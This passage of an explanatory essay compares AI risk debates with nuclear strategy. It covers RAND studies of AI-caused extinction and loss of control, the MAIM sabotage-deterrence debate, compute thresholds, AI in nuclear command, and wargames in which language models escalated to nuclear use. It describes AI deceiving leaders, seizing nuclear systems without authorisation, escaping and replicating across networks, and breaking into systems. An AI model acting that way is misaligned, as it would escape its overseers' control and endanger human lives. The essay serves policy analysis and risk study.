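Some of the confusion comes from the word "existential". The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects a definition that covers only human extinction. One problem is that humanity will inevitably die out, so the timing matters. The Observatory's phrase "over any timespan" is therefore too loose, because an extinction millions of years after a takeover would be very different from one next decade. Permanent rule by an AI could also be a disaster even if nobody died. But RAND's analysts had good reason to test extinction specifically, because the 2023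 *Statement on AI Risk* used that word.

### What did the two sides actually disagree about?

RAND and the Observatory disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. The Observatory summarized RAND's conclusion as "It turns out it is very hard for AI to kill us all", but Vermeer had added in Scientific American that this was "not completely out of the realm of possibility". The Observatory also complained that the only response RAND accepted was some AI safety research. Vermeer had also recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance.

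However, the Observatory was right that the full report gave more cause for concern than the article did. RAND's analysts saw serious risks in AI deceiving leaders or controlling nuclear systems without authorisation, even though neither would kill everyone. They also thought various human actors could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future. The Observatory praised them for studying what AI could do rather than what it would want.

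In the passages that The Sociable quotes, RAND allows for an AI using human helpers as well as robots. The Observatory nonetheless criticises RAND for assuming that the AI would need capable robots, and says the AI could hire people to do its physical work. Hiring people would not solve the harder problem that RAND raises, which is how the AI would reach isolated communities once the pandemic had begun and its helpers were dying.

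The two sides would still disagree about policy even if they understood each other perfectly. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Observatory considers it irresponsible to wait and see. Vermeer is surely right that people want the benefits, but they must still decide how much risk of extinction to accept in return. Their answer may depend on whether they think a pause would delay useful medicines by a year or by decades.

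### Other work at RAND

RAND's analysts do not share one view of AI. In July 2025, less than three months after the extinction report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of losing control of AI "increasingly plausible". It cited early signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models.

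Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no shared framework for analysing the danger and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Ordinary cybersecurity might not be enough, and containment might fail if an AI gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed. They recommended agreed definitions, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and containment measures that people could use quickly. Their work is much closer to the Observatory's concern than the extinction study was, although they were mainly preparing for disruption to essential services.

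Vermeer went on to study loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials. The players faced a huge cyberattack, and nobody knew who was responsible. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

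The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many said current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response to an AI that had spread so widely might be almost impossible. They wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, backup systems for essential services and a plan written before the crisis.

The exercise tested how officials might respond to a rogue AI. It cannot show how likely one is, because the designers had decided that the agents would escape and spread. The funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on AI risk, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

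*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025) examines three extreme ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. Vermeer could take this danger seriously and still have doubts about extinction, because a rogue AI could do terrible damage and leave many survivors.

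Other RAND analysts are more optimistic. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a forum post, discusses a RAND paper predicting that "practical safeguards" will protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy, so that countries can cope when things go wrong.

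In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) took a different approach, using models of populations and ecosystems to derive three indicators of risk from AI. Alvin Moon worked on both this paper and the extinction report.

An example from population biology shows why this could be useful. Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue program are running, and each makes an average of 0.8 new copies before someone deletes it. After ten generations, about 107 copies remain. If each makes 1.2 new copies instead, there are about 6,200. Specialists could measure this rate and try to push it below one without agreeing on whether the program has intentions or could kill everyone.

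### What has changed since the report?

AI systems have since become better at gaining access to computer systems without permission. The Sociable took the extinction report to mean that an AI could cause nuclear war only if people gave it access to the systems that control the weapons. But after the break-ins of summer 2026, analysts can no longer assume that AI will stay within the access people give it. A company's network is still a much easier target than a nuclear launch system, which may not be connected to the internet.

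The same incidents provide weaker evidence about deception. People discovered these break-ins, so the models did not hide their actions long enough to carry out any of RAND's scenarios. But the record would not include a break-in that a model successfully hid.

The claim that an AI would need human maintainers has held up better. Power stations, data centres and chip factories still depend on human workers, and an AI that killed those workers today would soon lose its electricity. The break-ins also did not show that any model aimed to kill everyone. The calculation about survivors does not depend on AI progress, since a disease that kills 99.99 percent of eight billion people leaves 800,000 alive.

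## Which ideas from nuclear strategy carry over to AI?

People who want to govern AI often borrow three ideas from the nuclear age: controlling the materials that make a weapon possible, deterring rivals with threats, and trading access to technology for inspections. Controlling materials carries over best, because advanced AI needs scarce chips much as a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but chip controls weaken as training methods improve. Deterrence carries over badly, and some of the sharpest critics of applying it to AI work at RAND. A treaty could use the trade of access for inspections as a model, but the countries with the best AI would have to accept limits on themselves.

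### Is computing power like plutonium?

IAEA inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb after losses in manufacturing. AI laws similarly set thresholds for the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

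The IAEA has been able to keep its 8 kg figure for plutonium for decades because of physics. A splitting plutonium nucleus releases neutrons that can split others, but in a small lump too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A skilled designer can use less plutonium by compressing it, so critics have argued that 8 kg is too high, but no design will make a bomb out of a few grams.

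Nobody has found such a minimum for the computation needed to train a dangerous AI model, and researchers keep finding methods that train more capable models with the same computation. If the first model able to help terrorists make a dangerous pathogen takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and better methods halve the requirement every year, a developer will need 4 × 10²⁵ / 2ᵗ operations after *t* years.

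| Years after the first such model | Operations needed | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Four times as many |
| 2 | 1 × 10²⁵ | The same |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | A quarter |
| 6 | 6.25 × 10²³ | One-sixteenth |

These figures are invented, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold as methods and hardware improve. But if regulators keep lowering it, it will also cover more developers and many harmless models.

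Developers can also make a model more capable after its initial training. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, points out that further training and added software can extend a model's abilities in ways its developers do not foresee.

Copying is a bigger problem. A spy who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, but one who steals a trained model gets the result of the computation used to train it for almost nothing. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have, and that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download. They also argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, whereas the same AI system might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate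 the contrast a little. France separates plutonium from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, so nuclear inspectors also sometimes have to judge what a legitimate plant is for.

The idea of controlling a scarce physical input survives these objections. Klyman and Piliero report that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power needed to build AI models. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them recommend controlling chips. In one of these works, Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. In another, Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips and developed their methods early.

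Panda's essay for the Federation of American Scientists explains why governments came to rely on controlling materials. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew before the first test that the bomb had no essential "secret" that could be kept to stop its spread, because physicists everywhere would come to understand the principles. Plutonium and enriched uranium were much harder to get than the knowledge. Chips are also hard to get, but each one becomes more useful as methods improve, so controlling them gives governments more time but not a permanent barrier.

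### Can states deter each other by threatening sabotage?

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is nuclear deterrence in both directions: each of two rivals could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Besides a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons that would survive such an attack, and a believable threat to use them, it requires three things:

- Each side can tell that an attack has happened and who launched it.
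- Both sides know which actions would bring retaliation.
- Leaders on both sides care enough about the consequences to hold back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it and get everyone killed. Threatened states would therefore sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling a training run, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to build superintelligence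 alone.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps: China expects that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless, so it prepares to sabotage the project, and the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. Some people predict from this that the United States will not build superintelligence alone. Others recommend that both countries advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage. Someone could believe that states will sabotage each other and still think that this would be a terrible basis for policy.

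Some simple arithmetic shows why the threat of sabotage may not be enough. Suppose a state would gain *G* if a hostile move succeeded and lose *L* if its rival responded effectively, and that the chance of an effective response is *p*. On average, the move is a bad bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which means:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

| Invented case | Gain | Loss | Chance of an effective response needed to deter |
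|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strike | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Race to superintelligence, where sabotage destroys only the project | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Race to superintelligence, where the rival also attacks other targets | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A nuclear attacker has so much to lose that even a small chance of retaliation should deter it. A state racing for superintelligence may lose only its project if a rival sabotages it, and it would also have lost the project by stopping. Iskander Rehman, Michael Mazarr and a colleague made this objection in a RAND critique of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter such races by threatening sabotage. MIRI adds that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it, so deterring a determined rival would require threatening things unrelated to AI, which is far more dangerous.

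Hendrycks and Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, later answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that the threat would be useful even if a rival pressed on, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might also avoid the riskiest methods so as not to provoke an attack. That is reasonable, but slowing a rival down is much less than MAD is supposed to achieve.

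### Would anyone know when to act?

In 1949, paper filters on American weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, doubts that there will be an equivalent way to detect the first superintelligence. Experts may not even agree that it has arrived. The cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek had already surprised American observers. Panda notes that even with the evidence from the filters, President Truman seems to have remained doubtful about the Soviet test well after 1949.

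Satellites can easily spot a large data centre because it uses a great deal of electricity and gives off heat, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a customer-service model or running AI that is designing its own successor. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want inspections, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten sabotage until inspections allow it to see that its rival has crossed a line.

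The line is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems develop the next generation without people. MIRI replies that companies will hand over research to AI gradually, so there will be no obvious moment to attack. Some critics fear that the last steps to superintelligence could take only days or weeks, although Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest months or years.

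Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a company might automate its research without any outsider knowing.

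Nuclear retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need this, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who causes the loss. But they also want states to use small acts of sabotage to signal growing alarm. A company whose training run fails for no clear reason may blame its own engineers, or the wrong country, and miss the signal. The officials in RAND's exercise on a rogue AI wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed.

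### Would sabotage stay limited?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats RAND's argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each government would watch the other's progress with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misreading. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

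Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be easier than that. Data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, many AI companies have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MIRI's evidence suggests the damage might still be temporary. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. MIRI also describes war games in which American and Chinese players repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing them but not stopping them, though it admits it has seen only a few such games.

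*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better security would make the problem worse. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the only credible threat left would be a missile attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their data centres in ways that rivals might see as a serious escalation. Mazarr, by contrast, wants governments to hide, disperse and defend their AI facilities so that nobody gains by attacking them.

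Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the critics at RAND blame MAIM for tensions that any race to superintelligence would create. They are probably right that spies and military hackers would target a rival's AI projects with or without a doctrine. But a government that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to hold back when its intelligence about a rival's project is unclear, and the rival may decide to strike first because of that promise.

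### What happened to the second strike?

Mazarr's most basic objection is that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Nuclear peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the description. They say that MAIM is pre-emption rather than retaliation, that the parallel with MAD was a teaching aid, and that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison. This answers the complaint that MAIM fails to meet the conditions for MAD, but it gives up much of the reassurance that the name's similarity to MAD provided. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States, China and Russia all have them.

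The argument that a state would risk war to stop a rival's superintelligence may depend more on nuclear weapons than on anything about AI. A state would take that risk mainly if it expected to be helpless afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja say that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises the possibility of a counterforce attack, in which one superpower tries to cripple the other's nuclear forces. If that became feasible, the weaker side would have a strong motive to act early.

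Rehman is more sceptical. AI might find submarines from tiny changes in water temperature or the wakes they leave, but it could also help hide them. A navy could send out swarms of underwater drones that imitate a submarine, or feed false images into an enemy's satellites. Rehman expects the advantage to pass back and forth, as it did during the Cold War. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, similarly thinks states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. If the losing side in an AI race could still destroy the winner's cities, it would have less reason to start a war over a data centre.

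RAND analysts have proposed alternatives that are closer to the original logic of MAD. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China gather better intelligence, keep roughly level in AI, make their societies harder to disrupt and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to be able to withstand AI-enabled attacks, whoever develops advanced AI first.

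Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly and in many small steps, so that nobody gains a decisive advantage overnight. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research could carry one country far ahead of its rivals, and that governments can't safely assume otherwise. They disagree about how AI will develop, which AI researchers also dispute and knowledge of nuclear history will not settle.

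### Can deterrence prevent an accident?

Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to do something. A government that loses control of its own AI has not decided to attack anyone, and threatening to retaliate against it would achieve nothing. The AI would probably harm its makers along with everyone else, so they already have a strong reason to avoid the accident. They may build it anyway because they think losing control is unlikely.

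A threat of sabotage could still help earlier, if it discouraged a government from starting a dangerous project. This is how MAIM addresses loss of control, whereas MAD had no way to deal with a bomb that went off by mistake. But once an AI system has escaped, its makers and their rivals need to cooperate to stop it, and years of sabotaging each other would make that harder.

Cold War strategists worried that a doomsday device might go off by accident, but the device would have been a crude machine without goals. Nuclear security means controlling people through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI safety may also mean controlling a system that can outwit the people in charge of it. Rehman considers this difference one of the main limits of the nuclear comparison.

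Nuclear history is more useful for understanding how organisations fail. Panda argues that misperception, poor communication and bad incentives drove the Cuban missile crisis and other dangerous moments more than the bomb did. An AI company can make the same kinds of mistake when it rushes a release or cuts testing short. This lesson applies whether or not AI resembles a weapon, and companies can use it without believing in superintelligence.

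### What would an AI treaty have to offer?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and agreed to inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. States that already had nuclear weapons promised to work towards disarmament. Panda calls the treaty a crowning achievement but says the bargain is now under stress. The table lists what the parties to an AI version might exchange.

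| Nuclear bargain | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Most states give up the bomb | Most states give up training the most powerful models | The models are useful in almost every industry, so this is a much bigger sacrifice |
| They get peaceful nuclear technology | They get to use advanced models that run on other countries' computers | The countries that own the computers could cut them off |
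| They let inspectors account for nuclear material | They let inspectors check chips and data centres | Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing |
| Nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament | Leading AI states limit their own training | Each leading state fears that the others will cheat |

The last row is likely to be the hardest. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues concluding that the later treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. The United States and China have not reached that point with AI.

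Some proposals do offer the other states something. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, would have its members regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay out. Poorer countries might reasonably object that this is a club of rich states controlling a technology everyone needs, which is also a common complaint about the nuclear treaty.

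Several leaders have called for an AI agency like the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have used the IAEA as a model, but calls the comparison conceptually flawed because AI has many uses. Most of the studies in Hatz's review that discuss such an agency also stress its limits. Software is hard to monitor, private companies do most AI development, and the IAEA has often struggled to enforce its own rules.

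Governments took a long time to build international nuclear controls. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. AI researchers who expect superintelligence within a few years do not think they have that long.

Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do with AI than what they possess. They point to the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the number of ships and required each side to warn the other in advance. An AI version could require warnings about serious incidents or the start of large training runs. Klyman and Piliero also suggest sharing safety technology, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Agreements like these are much easier to reach than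 a full treaty, because nobody has to define a dangerous quantity of computing power or give up a lead. Such agreements would do less to stop a criminal group or an AI system that no government controls.

### Does the comparison help the two groups understand each other?

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two differ, because the comparison provides concepts such as deterrence, gives governments lessons from plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But if similarities and differences both count in its favour, the comparison can hardly fail. Hatz also reviewed only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the review was unlikely to include people who thought the comparison pointless.

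The argument over MAIM is better evidence that nuclear concepts can work as a common language. MIRI took its conditions for successful deterrence partly from earlier work by Mazarr, a defence analyst, and used them to show where MAIM, a proposal by AI specialists, was weak. MIRI and RAND have very different views of AI, yet both found that MAIM lacked a clear red line, a reliable way to monitor it and a convincing threat. Hendrycks and Khoja could then answer each point without anyone first having to agree on how likely superintelligence was.

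The same argument shows how the comparison can mislead. The name MAIM led strategists to look for a second-strike capability, and Hendrycks and Khoja later complained that critics were judging it by the wrong standard. "An IAEA for AI" can mislead people in the same way as "verification". Two specialists who support such an agency could find out whether they agree by asking each other what its inspectors would count and what would happen when the number became outdated.

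## Is AI in nuclear command the danger both groups mean?

Nuclear specialists and AI researchers often have different dangers in mind when they warn about AI. Nuclear specialists tend to think first of AI inside the systems that warn of an attack, advise a president and carry launch orders, where an error could start a war. Many AI researchers worry more about AI escaping human control, and this could begin in a company's data centre with no connection to weapons. The two concerns overlap, since some nuclear specialists also worry about AI outside nuclear systems, and an AI that escaped human control might try to reach those systems.

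Interviews from July 2025 mostly fit this pattern. Dozens of nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago to teach Nobel laureates about nuclear war, and a reporter for Angry Planet asked roughly a dozen of them about AI. They thought militaries would inevitably combine it with nuclear weapons and had probably started. Mallory Stewart, the former arms control official, named three dangers: an AI that makes decisions, one that hackers can attack and one that hallucinates, or makes things up. None of these requires an AI with goals of its own. But the reporter was asking about AI and nuclear weapons at a meeting on nuclear war, so the answers are weak evidence of how the experts see AI in general. Stewart also pointed out that AI's capacity keeps evolving, unlike the basic capacity of a nuclear weapon, and this continuing change is one of the AI researchers' main worries.

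Films have shaped how the public pictures the danger. The journalist Joshua Keating said on a Lawfare podcast that several people at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had assured him they were not building Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a "misleading caricature" because nobody has seriously proposed it.

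Lin's own examples are less dramatic. Besides the use of AI to find submarines, he imagines a military letting an AI attack satellites with non-nuclear weapons. The AI might destroy a satellite that also serves the other side's nuclear forces, even though no AI is involved in nuclear command.

### Where could AI enter nuclear command?

The table shows the eight uses of AI that participants listed at the Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026. Many of the risk ratings come from a paper Austin Long wrote for the meeting. Long is a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the US Joint Staff.

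| Function | What AI might do | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate nuclear explosions and ageing warheads | Participants thought it might be lower than for other uses |
| Situation monitoring | Combine satellite and radar data to detect a launch | Long expects a modest risk of false alarms |
| Decision-making | Advise a president or commander | Participants thought it could be extreme |
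| Planning | Sort satellite images, draft attack plans | Long puts it on the less risky side |
| Communications | Find new routes for messages when an attack has cut the old ones | Long considers it fairly low |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predict which parts will fail | Long considers it modest or negligible |
| Force management | Organise training, supplies and deployments | Long considers it modest or negligible |
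| Force direction | Choose another missile when one fails at launch | Long considers it high if AI redesigns the attack itself |

Long does not expect AI to add many false alarms, because the American warning systems it would replace already process infrared and radar data largely automatically.

Lin is more worried about warning. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. A realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI that judged only those data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. Long and Lin may disagree less than it seems, because Long has in mind an AI that also uses intelligence about the enemy's readiness, while Lin's uses only sensor data. Engineers could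 test both designs on a recording like the 1979 tape.

Advice to a president is harder to classify because it can change by small steps. American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, called the Black Book. Long imagines putting its pages on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then having the software offer information the president seems to want but hasn't asked for. Finally, the software might recommend a course of action. Each step could seem reasonable, but Long thinks each probably adds risk. The Federation of American Scientists has a similar worry about tools that officers adopt for support work and gradually start using for decisions. It suggests requiring a new review and new tests before a tool's use changes in this way.

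### Would any leader let a machine decide?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to hand over the decision to launch. Opponents can still fool AI systems by manipulating their inputs, and there is no data from a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. American law calls for a human role in nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Political leaders, especially dictators, also like to make important decisions themselves. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 published AI-related requests from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions, though a military might keep such a project secret.

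The Soviet Union fits this argument poorly. Its leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their generals, so they built a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once switched on, it could enable a launch under certain conditions without further action by the leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker would still have had to send the final order. Long suggests that a ruler with similar fears might one day want an AI copy of his judgment to take over if he died.

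Keeping a person in charge also leaves many questions unresolved. Kimball calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or who would enforce it. Al-Sibai reports in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War* that deterrence experts fear people could rely on AI so heavily that they would launch on its instructions. AI Frontiers considers this very unlikely because leaders trust their own judgment. But even a president who never consults a chatbot may act on a warning, or choose from a list of options, that officers used a chatbot to prepare.

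### Why can a slow decision be safer?

Militaries usually want to decide faster than their enemies, but delay can stop a crisis from getting worse. At the Federation of American Scientists meeting, one speaker defended slow responses to possible nuclear escalation. Talking to the other side takes time and gives both governments a chance to hold back. The Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, by contrast, treats adopting AI as a race.

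Leaders under stress tend to seize on the first ideas they hear, and hours of discussion can expose the bad ones. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them, according to AI Frontiers.

AI Frontiers raises particular concern about hypersonic glide missiles, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and choose a response, and such a missile could leave them less than ten. A country whose satellites can detect the launch would lose less time.

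AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile will land in 20 minutes and officers need eight minutes to judge the radar data. If AI cuts this to two minutes, the president has 18 minutes to think instead of 12. But if commanders use the faster analysis to plan a launch six minutes earlier, the president still has only 12 minutes.

### What did the King's College simulations test?

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports the best-known test of AI in a nuclear crisis. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn had three steps:

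1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could be different.

Both sides' actions then took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

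The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each of Payne's four levels. Nuclear signalling began when a model announced that it was considering nuclear weapons, and tactical use began with a nuclear strike on a military target. A strategic threat was a threat to destroy cities, and strategic war meant attacking them.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
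|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games (20 out of 21). Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games too, and the matching figures caused some confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to signalling in its headline and to tactical use in a quotation from Payne.

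The figure does not mean that models chose nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. With two players, 329 turns make 658 choices, or about 31 per game. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be:

1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%

This is only an illustration, because choices in a crisis affect one another. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, calculates that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or a higher level in at most 11 percent of its actions. Payne's scale also ranks threats against cities above a limited strike, so a model could apparently reach the level of tactical use without firing anything.

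The post's main complaint is about accidents. Once a model had reached signalling, each of its actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more aggressive, never milder. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into strategic war, which only Gemini chose deliberately, and only once. Payne reports all this, but the charts of what the models did include the accidents.

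The instructions also gave a model trying to win good reasons to escalate. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win everything. Even so, the rules did not fully determine how the models played. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a game without a deadline, neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

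GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate was zero without a deadline and 75 percent with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

### Do the results apply to real commanders?

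In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that a wargame between models provides data about models and very little about people. Militaries use wargames to study how people decide under uncertainty and pressure. Officers' careers, fears and habits influence how they play, and afterwards they can discuss why they acted as they did.

Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalated because of the texts they were trained on. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in those texts. This explanation is plausible, but the simulations did not test it. Researchers could test it by training similar models on different collections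 of writing about strategy.

Other experiments suggest that models do not have a fixed attitude to nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models scenarios written by international relations experts. In crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, and no model chose a strike in more than 1.9 percent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts.

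Even the language a game is played in can affect whether a model launches nuclear weapons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already far ahead, it launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every language and scenario, though it had been the most restrained model in Payne's games without deadlines.

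An officer therefore cannot assume that a model that gave cautious advice in a test will do so in a real crisis. This matters because militaries already use AI to support decisions. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that AI already advises human strategists.

None of these experiments shows whether commanders would follow a model's advice. A better test would put experienced officers through a simulated crisis, give only some of them advice from a model, and compare their decisions. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting also wanted to test people and AI together rather than the model alone.

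### Why do many nuclear specialists look first at organisations?

Nuclear weapons have come close to disaster many times without any AI. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used such near misses to test two theories about accidents in organisations.

High reliability theory came from researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents are surprisingly rare. They concluded that an organisation can operate dangerous technology very safely if its leaders put safety first, important parts have backups, trained people on the spot can act quickly, and everyone learns from mistakes.

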